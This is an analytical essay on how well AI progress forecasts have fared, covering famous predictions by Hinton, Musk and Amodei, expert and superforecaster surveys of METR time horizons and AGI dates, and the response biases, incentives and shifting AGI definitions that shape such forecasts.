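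In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI now reads many kinds of scan well, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not begin even a small service until 2025. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but such services have spread slowly since and still cover only selected cities.

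Musk also predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. He gave no test for his prediction. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored well below an ordinary adult at storing memories, so the prediction failed by that standard.

Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by "2026 or 2027". In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Neither prediction should count as a success or a failure yet, because the first runs to the end of 2027 and the second can't be fully judged before 2030.

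Sceptics have most often gone wrong by treating a temporary weakness as a lasting one. The optimists' usual mistake was to assume that a machine would replace workers soon after it could do the most visible part of their job. But these predictions are a poor sample of what researchers in general believed, because they are all famous and people remember the ones that failed spectacularly.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

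Short-term forecasts from many people give fairer evidence. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how far METR's 80% time horizon would rise by the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would have doubled twice between 20 April and the end of the year, reaching 6 hours, so the experts were in effect predicting a marked slowdown. They expected models to reach 8 hours only by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028.

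In another 2026 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's benchmark forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the panel's AGI date is too late, because METR's tasks do not require learning on the job.

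Participants in another survey did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The participants' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, far earlier than the dates from the academic surveys. One good year on benchmarks is weak support for a forecast about every cognitive task, and people who take part in such a survey probably follow AI unusually closely.

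Some of the best-known forecasters have moved their AGI dates in one direction and then the other. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals, because an average can change when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. FutureSearch (2026) links the 2026 change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

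Moving a forecast later does not necessarily mean the original was unreasonable, since each year without AGI should push a forecaster's median somewhat later if nothing else changes. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more worrying, because it suggests that people are reacting too slowly to the evidence. In successive rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 2, 12 and 5 years earlier, although some of that may come from changes in who replied.

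### Who answers and what they stand to gain

Low response rates make it hard to know whom a survey represents. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which covers AI Impacts' 2023 round, objected that only 15% had replied and that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. The rate has since fallen to 10%. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but it could not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never answered.

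The likely biases also differ in direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people optimistic about the field's potential. But Portfolio reports that researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample, because those companies publish less at the venues it uses. These researchers may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading laboratories (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

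Company researchers know about unpublished results, but they also have more to gain. Fortune (2025) reports that many researchers see the dates given by laboratory leaders as marketing, and that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. An academic who has spent a career on symbolic AI would also benefit if people believed that AGI needed it. Even a dispute about forecasters can involve a commercial interest. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them, saying that the full report gives a very different account.

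The definition of AGI can change an answer by more than any of these biases. The Cybernews survey counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. More than a fifth of respondents thought such a system already existed. FutureSearch applies one definition to all the individual forecasters it compares, but admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. In a single post, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI in a footnote as beating the top human performance, but requires only the 90th percentile in the main text.

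The main text avoids one source of confusion by comparing AI with how professionals performed in 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard would keep rising as people used AI to get better at their jobs.
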